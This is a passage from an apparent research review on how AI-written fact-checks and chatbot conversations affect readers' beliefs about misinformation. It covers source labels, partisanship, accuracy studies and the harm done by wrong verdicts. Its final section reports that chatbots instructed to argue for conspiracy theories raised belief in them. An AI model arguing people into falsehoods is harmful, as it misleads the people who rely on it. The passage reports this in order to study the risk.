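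A system will also tend to miss some kinds of posts more than others, such as claims about events too recent for good sources to exist and posts that mislead without stating anything false. Pennycook and colleagues worry about misleading posts even with human fact-checkers, since labels on blatant fabrications may make unlabeled, slanted stories seem more accurate. Posters could also learn which phrasings avoid correction, and the lack of a correction would then imply approval of deceptive posts as much as honest ones.

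*Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) describes an experiment close to this situation. Participants imagined a feed in which a computer program checked posts, and then saw four false posts, two with a warning and two without. They could like, comment on or share each one. The design cannot isolate an implied truth effect, because any difference between labelled and unlabelled posts combines the warnings' negative effect on the labelled ones with a possible boost to the unlabelled ones. Measuring the boost would take another group that saw the same posts with no labels and no mention of a checker.

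No platform is near this level of coverage, though AI systems already scan X for posts that need notes. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, about twice the rate for notes written by people, but most notes of either kind never got enough ratings. As long as human raters decide which notes appear, faster AI writers alone will not make the lack of a note evidence that a post is accurate.

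A platform that checked every post could avoid much of the ambiguity by putting a small "checked, no problem found" mark on those that passed. This would separate them from posts the system had not reached or could not settle. Many posts could fall into the last group, since Grok gave a mixed answer on 20.0% of the posts it answered questions about and declined to judge another 2.1%. Without the mark, if the system stayed silent on those posts, readers would think they had passed.

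## Corrections by AI: the effect of the source and of length

In most experiments so far, participants thought the correction came from another user, a health agency or a fact-checker. An AI correction has a different source and can be much longer, since a language model can write two pages almost as easily as two sentences. Either difference could change how much readers believe it.

Li (2026) found in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that raters on X gave AI-written community notes higher helpfulness scores than human-written notes on the same posts. The raters may have preferred the writing, the evidence, or the idea of a machine checking facts. Only an experiment that shows the same text under different names can isolate the effect of the source.

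### Who asks Grok and Perplexity, and what they are told

In the 1.67 million requests studied in *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's requesters lean Republican and Perplexity's lean Democratic. Users from both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots are more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and with crowds of ordinary raters found the same imbalance. Many people who read those replies are presumably Republicans too, so the overall effect of AI replies depends heavily on how Republicans respond to them.

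The answer also depends on the bot. When Grok and Perplexity had both rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, while Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. At least some of the public bot's shortfall therefore comes from how X runs it in threads.

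AI replies may also be displacing other corrections. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people proposed substantially fewer community notes after Grok's launch. The researchers do not show that Grok caused the decline, but they suspect that AI replies replace notes more than they add to them. If so, comparing an AI reply with a human correction is often more useful than comparing it with no correction.

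The paper also reports a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing AI fact-checks made their beliefs meaningfully more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. That comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the claims, questions and participants differ between studies. Professional fact-checks also vary a lot in their effects.

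When participants learned which model had written the fact-checks, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. An experiment that hid the model's name would have missed this difference. Users on X see the name because every reply from Grok appears under its account.

### The same reply from a bot and from a person

In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments that put identical short replies under a bot's name and a person's. They recruited 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Some parents saw an imitation Reddit thread in which a user claimed that the vaccine raises the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. A correction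 followed, either from an account called "AI_checker" or from an ordinary user. A control group saw no thread.

The parents then rated the claim on a five-point scale, which the researchers reversed so that higher scores meant more accurate beliefs. The average was 3.53 after the AI reply, 3.34 after the user's reply and 3.26 in the control group. Only the average after the AI reply was significantly higher than the control group's (p = .04).

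The direct comparison between the bot and the user was not significant, so it does not show that the bot did better. The table shows why. Its intervals are calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes, without the stricter adjustment for multiple comparisons that Tang and colleagues applied.

| Comparison | Difference in belief accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
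| AI reply against control | +0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |
| User reply against control | +0.08 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| AI reply against user reply | +0.19 | −0.03 to 0.41 |

The first two intervals mostly overlap. If both replies really raised accuracy by 0.17 points, chance could easily produce one estimate slightly above that and one slightly below, with only the higher one reaching significance. The data are also compatible with a real advantage for the bot of as much as 0.4 points. They are too imprecise to show whether the bot's reply is more effective, and they come from a single message about a single claim.

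Depending on the group, only 46% to 60% of parents correctly recalled the source of the first correction. Not noticing the source would dilute any effect it had, although the results were similar among parents who remembered it.

#### When someone changes the subject

Real threads seldom end with the correction. In four other versions, a new user replied to the AI that even if the vaccine doesn't cause multiple sclerosis, their children don't need it because they aren't having sex. Tang and colleagues left this claim unanswered in one version. In the other three, the bot repeated its first correction, the bot addressed the new claim, or a user addressed it.

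These versions did not differ detectably on either claim or on attitudes to the vaccine. A bot that answered the new point did no better than one that ignored it. Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became resistant to change once a second false claim appeared.

A simpler explanation for the second claim is that it did not measurably lower parents' scores, so a correction had little to undo. Parents who saw the claim without a correction scored 3.60, and parents who never saw it scored 3.58. With about 220 parents in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of 0.2 points, which is larger than the typical effect of a user's comment. For the first claim, the average in all four versions (3.42 to 3.50) stayed above the control group's 3.26, so the early correction may have kept some of its effect, but those differences were not significant either.

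#### Larger tests of the label

Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with a much larger sample of 3,978 people. They described fact-checks either as human work or as AI-assisted, meaning that AI had either written the fact-check or retrieved one written by a person. Fact-checks described as AI-assisted still helped participants tell true claims from false ones, even participants who had no favourable view of AI beforehand. Republicans sometimes saw less political bias in a fact-check when it was described as AI-assisted.

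Experiments on longer messages had similar results. Cornell University researcher Esther Boissin had participants discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief fell equally in both groups. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label.

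In *Artificial Influence?*, ChatGPT made people less certain of false or unsupported beliefs, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view. An expert did significantly better than a fellow survey taker, but ChatGPT did not. ChatGPT's effect did not depend on how objective or knowledgeable participants thought AI was.

An AI label alone rarely weakens a correction much, and there is little sign that it strengthens one for readers in general. The exceptions mostly involve politics. These results offer some reassurance that findings about corrections from other users also apply to corrections from Grok.

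### AI labels and Republican readers

Many Republicans think fact-checkers favour the other side, and an AI might avoid that suspicion. Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, tested this in September 2025 with 1,450 Republicans. Each person scrolled through 17 posts on an imitation of Facebook and could like, share or comment on them. In each post, a fictional Republican endorsed a real statement by Donald Trump, and 12 of the posts were misleading. Each misleading post was equally likely to have no label or a label attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

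The AI label reduced engagement with misleading posts the most, though barely more than the label from other users. Hegemann had predicted that the AI label would be the least effective. The main analysis leaves out 241 people who did not engage with any post. The table also gives the result with everyone included, which is the safer comparison because a label could have caused someone not to engage with any post.

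| Source named on the label | People who engaged at least once (1,209) | Everyone (1,450) |
|---|---|---|
| No label (share of posts engaged with) | 57.5% | 53.3% |
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Other users | −2.1 points | −2.7 points |
| AI | −2.3 points | −2.8 points |

The AI label reduced engagement with misleading posts more than the fact-checkers' label did, by about one like, share or comment for every 80 posts. This difference was statistically significant in both analyses. Hegemann concludes that labels from fact-checkers do not influence these users. The effect of those labels was not significant in the main analysis or when the sample was weighted to match Republicans nationally, but it was significant when everyone was included.

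The labels widened the gap in engagement between true and misleading posts. Without labels, participants engaged with true posts more than with misleading ones by 1.5 percentage points. With labels, which also appeared on some true posts, the gap was 4.4 points. But the experiment did not measure beliefs, and it counted angry comments and approving shares alike as engagement.

Hegemann's (2025) summary of the work, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers and other users. Chae and Tewksbury's finding about perceived bias supports this explanation, but the near tie between AI and other users fits it less well. The near tie suggests that the fact-checkers' label may have been unusually weak, rather than the AI label unusually strong.

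A smaller study found almost the opposite. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks attributed to AI reduced belief in false news more than those attributed to humans, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the news source.

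One of these studies measured engagement and the other measured belief. They also come from different periods. Shan and colleagues used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had talked to a chatbot, and Hegemann cites a 2020 experiment in which an AI warning made Republicans more willing to share false news. Familiarity may have changed how Republicans see AI. But 370 people is a small sample for comparing how two political groups react to two kinds of fact-checker, and the safest reading is that neither party consistently favours AI corrections.

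### When readers think the AI takes sides

Unlike the vague label "AI", Grok is a particular product with a well-known owner, Elon Musk, and a political reputation. If that reputation caused the split between Republicans and Democrats in the experiment with 1,592 people, an openly partisan chatbot should fail to persuade people on the other side.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking chatbots. One searched only left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC and was instructed to take a left-leaning view. The other used right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and was instructed to take a right-leaning view. Both opened with a verdict, wrote fewer than 300 words and cited at least three sources, including a fact-checking site where possible.

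In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned a left-leaning chatbot about four of the headlines and a right-leaning chatbot about the other four, and rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people each chose one of the two chatbots to use for all eight headlines. Liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot 88.8% of the time, and conservatives chose the right-leaning one 64.2% of the time.

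When the chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in it fell by an average of 0.78 points in the first study and 0.85 in the second. How far participants thought the chatbot's politics were from their own made no detectable difference to this. It mattered only for true headlines, and mainly those that clashed with the reader's politics. The model from the first study gives the change in trust for each extra step of political distance between reader and chatbot, on a seven-point scale:

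change in trust per step = 0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline)

When a headline was four steps from the reader's own position, each further step between reader and chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A conservative's trust would rise least when a left-leaning chatbot confirmed news that helps Democrats. The second study did not find this interaction, perhaps because most people had picked a chatbot they agreed with.

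The falls in trust are much larger than the tenth of a point that a stranger's comment achieves, but the situations are very different. Participants had to question the chatbot, read its answer and then immediately rate the same headline again. No comparison group re-rated headlines without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from people giving the answer that seemed expected. Participants had also requested the check themselves rather than seeing it as onlookers. The chatbots could lower trust in true headlines just as effectively when they got the verdict wrong.

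Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In that study, 2,144 Americans each discussed one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT over three rounds, and some read the warning beforehand. He, Horne and Nevo gave no such warning. Their participants had to work out the chatbot's politics from a list of news outlets and from its answers, by which time they had also read its evidence.

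The split over Grok may arise because its name reminds readers of years of argument about its politics before they read the reply, while Perplexity's name does not. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly. If it is right, the effect of an AI reply depends partly on public disputes unrelated to the claim and could change within months.

### Conversations that change conspiracy beliefs

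The most impressive evidence for AI corrections comes from conversations rather than replies to posts. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect was undiminished two months later. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, which tend to be smaller or absent among committed believers.

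In this procedure, a participant names a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explains what persuaded them. An AI chatbot condenses this into one statement, which the participant rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argues against the participant's own reasons over several rounds, after which the participant rates the statement again.

If someone told the chatbot that leftover antibiotics had cured their flu and that drug companies were therefore hiding a cheap cure, it could ask how long they had been ill, explain how flu usually progresses and respond to whatever they said next. Grok's single reply under the antibiotics post has to work for everyone who scrolls past.

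These experiments use volunteers who have agreed to read and answer. The researchers keep only those who rate their belief in their theory at 50 or above out of 100, so average belief starts at around 80 and can fall a long way. Most onlookers on social media start much lower, and many have no opinion about the claim until they see it.

### What the conversation can do without

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 American believers in total. The table shows the average fall in belief for the main versions.

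| What the researchers did | Experiment | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the usual conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as possible | 1 | 13.8 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments | 1 | **3.8** |
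| Ran the usual conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| Replaced the conversation with one message | 2 | 11.8 |
| Had the AI talk about something else, such as cats and dogs | 2 | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the usual conversation. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. It moved 5.7% of believers from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side, compared with 16.5% in the usual conversation.

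The brief version used about half as many words as the usual one, with no detectable loss of effect. Its effect was probably between 1.5 points smaller and 6.9 points larger than that of the usual version (95% credible interval). A single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, although the interval is wide (58% to 101%).

Even the brief conversations averaged 588 words and nearly 18 separate factual claims, spread over three messages of about 200 words each. The longer of the two possible replies to the antibiotics post, which explained why the man might have recovered anyway, had 33 words. No version used a single, very short message, so the experiments do not show how much of the effect would remain if the correction were only two sentences long.

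The AI conversations bear on whether the source of a correction matters. Telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. It should have weakened it considerably if the conversations worked because people defer to a seemingly neutral machine. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average). The researchers suggest that humans could do about as well if they had the same evidence to hand.

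### A flat denial against a reason

The version without evidence resembles a reply that just says "This is false", but is much longer. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, made a closer comparison. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Some had a conversation in which the AI answered the specific claim they had made, some had an unrelated conversation, and some read only a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.

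The tailored conversations lowered confidence in the fraud claims more than either alternative. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to people's information or to their values. People who most strongly denied the election result changed the most, whereas in *Just the Facts* the effect was about the same size at every starting level of belief.

This seems to contradict the experiments on user comments, in which bare denials worked about as well as comments with links. Much of the difference is due to the audiences. Stöckel and colleagues' participants were mostly seeing a claim for the first time and had no reasons of their own to believe it, so a bare denial could be enough to make them doubt it. Someone who has believed for four years that an election was stolen has already heard many people deny it, so they would learn nothing new from another denial,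 but they might from a response to their best piece of evidence.

A conversation also differs from a flat denial in length, attention and back-and-forth, so the experiment by Hopkins and colleagues can't show that the reasons alone made the difference. The single-message result makes it more likely that they did, because a single message had most of the effect without the back-and-forth.

#### How large the advantage is

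The effect of conversations looks less extraordinary when measured as a percentage of starting belief. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, from a starting level of about 81, or 16%. The single message lowered it by 10.3 points, or 13%. In Altay and colleagues' experiment, a one-line comment with a link to a fact-check lowered belief by 7% to 11%, and warning labels in the large American study lowered it by nearly 28%.

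These percentages come from different scales and different claims, so small gaps between them mean little. The AI conversations reduced belief about as much as labels and comments did, but among people who were 80% sure of a theory they had picked themselves. Most people who saw the labels and comments had no stake in the headline. The conversations worked even for people who called their theory very important to how they see the world.

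### Detail, confidence and appeals to authority

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of short AI answers in an experiment with 304 Americans. Detailed answers had more facts, statistics and named sources than plain ones. Confidence was low, medium or high, depending on whether the answer used hedges such as "might" and "possibly" or strong terms such as "clearly" and "proven".

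Participants judged factual statements and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, which they could not leave at the midpoint. They then read the AI's answer and moved the slider again. This let the researchers distinguish a change in strength, such as going from 80% to 60%, from a switch to the other side of the midpoint.

Detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but fewer people switched sides. Perhaps readers who disagree take a word like "proven" as a challenge, though the experiment did not test the reason.

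Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often. In many of these cases, they had misunderstood which side the AI was on, and such misunderstandings were more common when the AI hedged. If Grok wrote that antibiotics "might not necessarily be the best option for flu", some onlookers might think it had partly endorsed them. A plain "Antibiotics don't cure the flu" avoids that risk, as long as the evidence justifies it.

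The kind of support matters too, at least for how credible an AI seems. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared corrections that gave evidence with corrections that appealed to authority, attributing them to a human, an AI or both together. An AI that appealed to authority lost credibility, though it lost less among people who already thought of machines as objective. On this evidence, Grok would do better to explain that flu is a virus than to say that doctors reject the claim. But credibility is a rating of the source, not a measure of whether beliefs changed, and Bode and Vraga's early experiments found that naming a respected source helped corrections made by people.

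Wu and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer as part of a task, as most studies of chatbots do. People skimming a thread may not take in enough of a reply for an extra statistic to matter.

### From a conversation to two sentences

The next table sets the conversations beside the situation of an onlooker in the antibiotics thread.

| | Conversation in an experiment | AI reply under a post |
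|---|---|---|
| The claim | One the participant already believes | Often new to the onlooker |
| The reasons the AI answers | The participant's own | The poster's, if the post gives any |
| Length | About 600 to 1,200 words | Often a few dozen words |
| Chance to object | Every round | Only by joining the thread in public |
| Attention | Part of a paid task | Optional |

*Just the Facts* tests three of these differences, at least in part. It shows that the AI does not need several rounds, that halving its word count makes little difference, and that evidence matters. Among onlookers who already believe the claim, a reply that gives a specific reason will therefore probably do better than a flat denial. For onlookers who have just encountered the claim, the experiments on user comments are a better guide, and they give little reason to expect an immediate difference between the two.

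Neither the size of the effect nor its durability carries over to brief corrections. A drop of 10 points among people who start at 80 is weak evidence about people who start at 40 and read a sixth as many words. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of full conversations lasted two months, whereas the tests of brief and single messages measured belief only immediately afterwards. A participant who has spent several minutes defending a theory and hearing the answers has also rehearsed the correction, which an onlooker has not, and people who forget a correction tend to drift back towards their earlier belief.

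The effect of tailoring is the largest unknown, because every version tested in *Just the Facts* was tailored. Even the single message answered the reasons that the participant had just typed. A public reply can do this only for the poster. Grok can explain why the man felt fine the next morning, which will help onlookers who were impressed by his story. It won't help an onlooker who believes in antibiotics because a family doctor always prescribed them for flu, since that reason doesn't appear in the post.

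The requester and the poster can have something closer to a conversation, since Grok will answer if either writes back. Some evidence suggests that this could affect what a poster writes next. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants then wrote a mock social media post, conversations against the theory made the posts much more accurate, while conversations for it had little effect.

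Those participants were undecided and talking in private. The man who posted about antibiotics has already told his followers that the pills work, and he would have to argue with Grok in front of them. In the study by Mosleh and colleagues, Twitter users whom bots corrected in public went on to retweet slightly lower-quality sources. Nobody has tested whether a patient, well-informed exchange would overcome that reaction or prolong it.

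## What happens when the AI correction is wrong or unsure

Onlookers can't easily tell a correct AI reply from a mistaken one. In Stöckel and colleagues' experiments, comments that disputed true posts lowered belief in those posts about as much as comments that disputed false posts did. If the same holds for AI replies, their value depends heavily on which mistakes the AI makes and how often.

### A good detector that did not help readers

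*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on AI fact-checks. In March 2023, the researchers showed 1,548 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, and a third could click to reveal the assessment.

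The researchers produced the assessments by asking ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) false. It did much worse on the 20 true ones, calling three true and four false and expressing uncertainty about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%.

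The assessments did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Among participants who always saw them, discernment in belief fell by 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9). Belief discernment hardly changed among those who could choose whether to see them, and discernment in sharing changed by less than one point in both groups.

Reviewers asked for a comparison with human fact-checks, so the researchers recruited another 611 people in 2024. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. The comparison slightly favors the human fact-checks because they were always right, opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The control group had also answered a year before the new participants.

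Most of the improvement in belief (15.6 of the 18.1 points) came from people believing more of the true headlines. Even the human fact-checks barely reduced belief in the false ones. So ChatGPT was probably held back mainly because it confirmed only three true headlines, while the human fact-checks confirmed all 20.

### Which verdicts did the damage

The next table compares participants who always saw ChatGPT's assessments with the control group. A dash means the difference was not significant.

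| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) | Change in willingness to share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | – | – |
| True | False | 4 | **−12.8** | – |
| False | Unsure | 2 | **+9.1** | **+9.8** |
| False | False | 18 | – | – |

Six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell. The four true headlines that ChatGPT rejected lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points (12.8 × 4/20), and the two false headlines it was unsure about raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points (9.1 × 2/20).

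It is more surprising that ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts had so little effect. Participants may already have rejected many of those headlines. The yes-or-no question also missed anyone who became more doubtful without changing their answer. But in other experiments, warning labels have clearly lowered belief in false headlines, so some participants here may have ignored ChatGPT.

The result for "unsure" answers is tentative because it rests on two headlines and an unplanned analysis. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often called the event "possible" but said it had no information about it. A reader inclined to dismiss the headline could take that as mild support.

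### People who choose to look

About half of the participants who could reveal the assessments looked at nearly all of them (36.7 out of 40 on average), and the rest looked at only a few (7.5 on average).

When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who chose to look at its assessment were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind.

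Participants chose whether to look at the assessments, so these gaps don't show that the assessments caused belief or sharing. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many who looked had already formed an opinion and wanted to confirm it, or to see whether the AI would get it wrong. Whatever their reasons, many of them still believed the headline after seeing a correct verdict.

People who tag Grok also choose to ask. Someone who likes the antibiotics post may hope for confirmation, and may still believe the post after a correction.

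### How accurate AI fact-checks are now

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and newer models are much better at checking claims. Their accuracy varies greatly with the kind of claim, mostly because some claims don't yet have good evidence for or against them.

#### Scientific claims

AI does best when it is given the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that combines several models to validate scientific claims. Adding GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 raised its score on the development data from 93.5% to 96.2%. The system then came first or tied for first in all four categories of a contest's blind test. Replying in a thread is harder because the AI has to find the evidence itself.

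An AI can also reach the correct verdict but give different reasons than a human would. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-32B each rejected most of ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. In the study's main dataset, only 10% to 19% of the models' lines of reasoning matched those of human fact-checkers. Most of the others were still supported by the evidence, but 6% to 9% were not. The antibiotics post is a relatively easy case because the science is settled and widely published.

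#### Political claims

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so calling a "False" claim "Mostly False" counted as an error. They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

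In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on fact-checking. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and rarely cited any sources. When models received summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score reached 0.90. The paper presents providing such summaries as the most promising approach to automated fact-checking.

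The 0.90 mostly measures how well a model can use an existing answer. Each summary stated PolitiFact's verdict, and the search system put the right summary among the top three results 96% of the time. This ability is useful on social media, where old falsehoods keep coming back, but the score is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

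Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Counting any error is a stricter standard than checking only the verdict, since a long answer can reach the correct conclusion and still get a date wrong.

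#### Propaganda and other false news

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots in July 2026 on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They wrote two questions about each story. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

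The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. The first page of ordinary search results failed to challenge a story more often than the chatbots did.

NewsGuard's own audits give similar figures. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January. NewsGuard also found that eight of 11 chatbots were more likely to repeat falsehoods when prompted in Mandarin than in English.

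#### Breaking news and war footage

The worst results come from new images and videos. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims just before it published its own articles on them. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. It did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

Of the 33 errors that came before publication, 27 involved pictures or footage. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Some errors were the reverse. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

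Several models corrected themselves after Full Fact published its articles online, but they sometimes made new errors. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps. Google also said that some of the models were out of date and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had published its fact-checks by then, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

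DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined an earlier case, in which an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times. Before a community note appeared, Grok wrongly confirmed in 31% of its answers that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. It sometimes confirmed and denied this within the same minute, so an onlooker's impression depended on which reply they read. Grok became more accurate once it began citing the note, but it still called the footage real in some answers.

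Fast AI replies can reach people before a falsehood has spread, but they come when the AI has the least evidence. If AI replies also discourage people from writing notes, they may reduce the evidence that makes later replies accurate.

#### True claims

Tests that use only false claims cannot show how often an AI rejects true ones. Every story in the NPR test was false, so a chatbot that rejected every story would have got a perfect score.

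Grok agreed with fact-checkers on 54.5% of sampled posts, but that figure combines true and false claims, so it does not isolate this error either. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* provides slightly more direct evidence. Its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated facts as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. A chatbot with an outdated figure could easily "correct" someone who has posted the new one.

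### Weighing right verdicts against wrong ones

A simple formula shows why wrong verdicts on true posts matter so much. Suppose a share *p* of the posts an AI checks are false. It correctly calls a share *s* of those false, and wrongly calls a share *f* of the true posts false. If any "false" verdict lowers belief by *d*, the average gain per checked post is:

net gain = *d* × [*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *f*]

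The first product is justified doubt, and the second is unjustified doubt. The table uses the same AI twice, with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. These values are illustrative, since nobody has a good estimate of *f*.

| | 60% of checked posts are false | 20% of checked posts are false |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt in the right place | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Doubt in the wrong place | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| **Net gain** | **0.44*d*** | **0.08*d*** |
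| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | 8% | 33% |

If *d* is 0.12 on a four-point scale, which is about the effect of a user's comment, the net gain is 0.05 points in the first case and 0.01 in the second. With these error rates, the gain falls to zero when 11% of the checked posts are false, and the AI does net harm when the share is lower. Checking every post in a feed of 950 true posts and 50 false ones would produce a net loss of 0.055*d* per post.

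So it helps that users choose which posts to ask about. Grok rated about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample as false, a share much closer to the first column than to the second. An AI system that checked every post would need a far lower *f* than one that checks only the posts users ask about.

The formula does not match the results of the 2023 experiment. With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, it predicts a gain of 0.35*d*, but discernment did not improve. One reason is that *d* varied between verdicts. Wrong "false" verdicts lowered belief by 12.8 points, while correct "false" verdicts had no detectable effect.

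Another reason is that the formula doesn't account for verdicts of "unsure" or "true". If the AI told readers that the false posts it missed were true, and this raised belief by *d*, the net gains in the table would fall to 0.32*d* and 0.04*d*. Correctly confirming true posts would raise the net gains, possibly by a lot, because most of the benefit of human fact-checks in the experiment came from greater belief in true headlines.

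The formula can also give a positive score to an AI that cannot tell true from false. If 60% of posts are false, a program that calls every post false scores 0.20*d*, even though readers' discernment would not change. The formula counts every mistake equally, whether the AI discredits a true celebrity rumour or an evacuation order.

### When an AI argues for the falsehood

An AI can also raise belief in a falsehood by arguing for it, as Costello and colleagues found when AI models talked with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In one experiment, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when instructed to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when instructed to argue against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the AI more informative and less adversarial when it argued for the theory.

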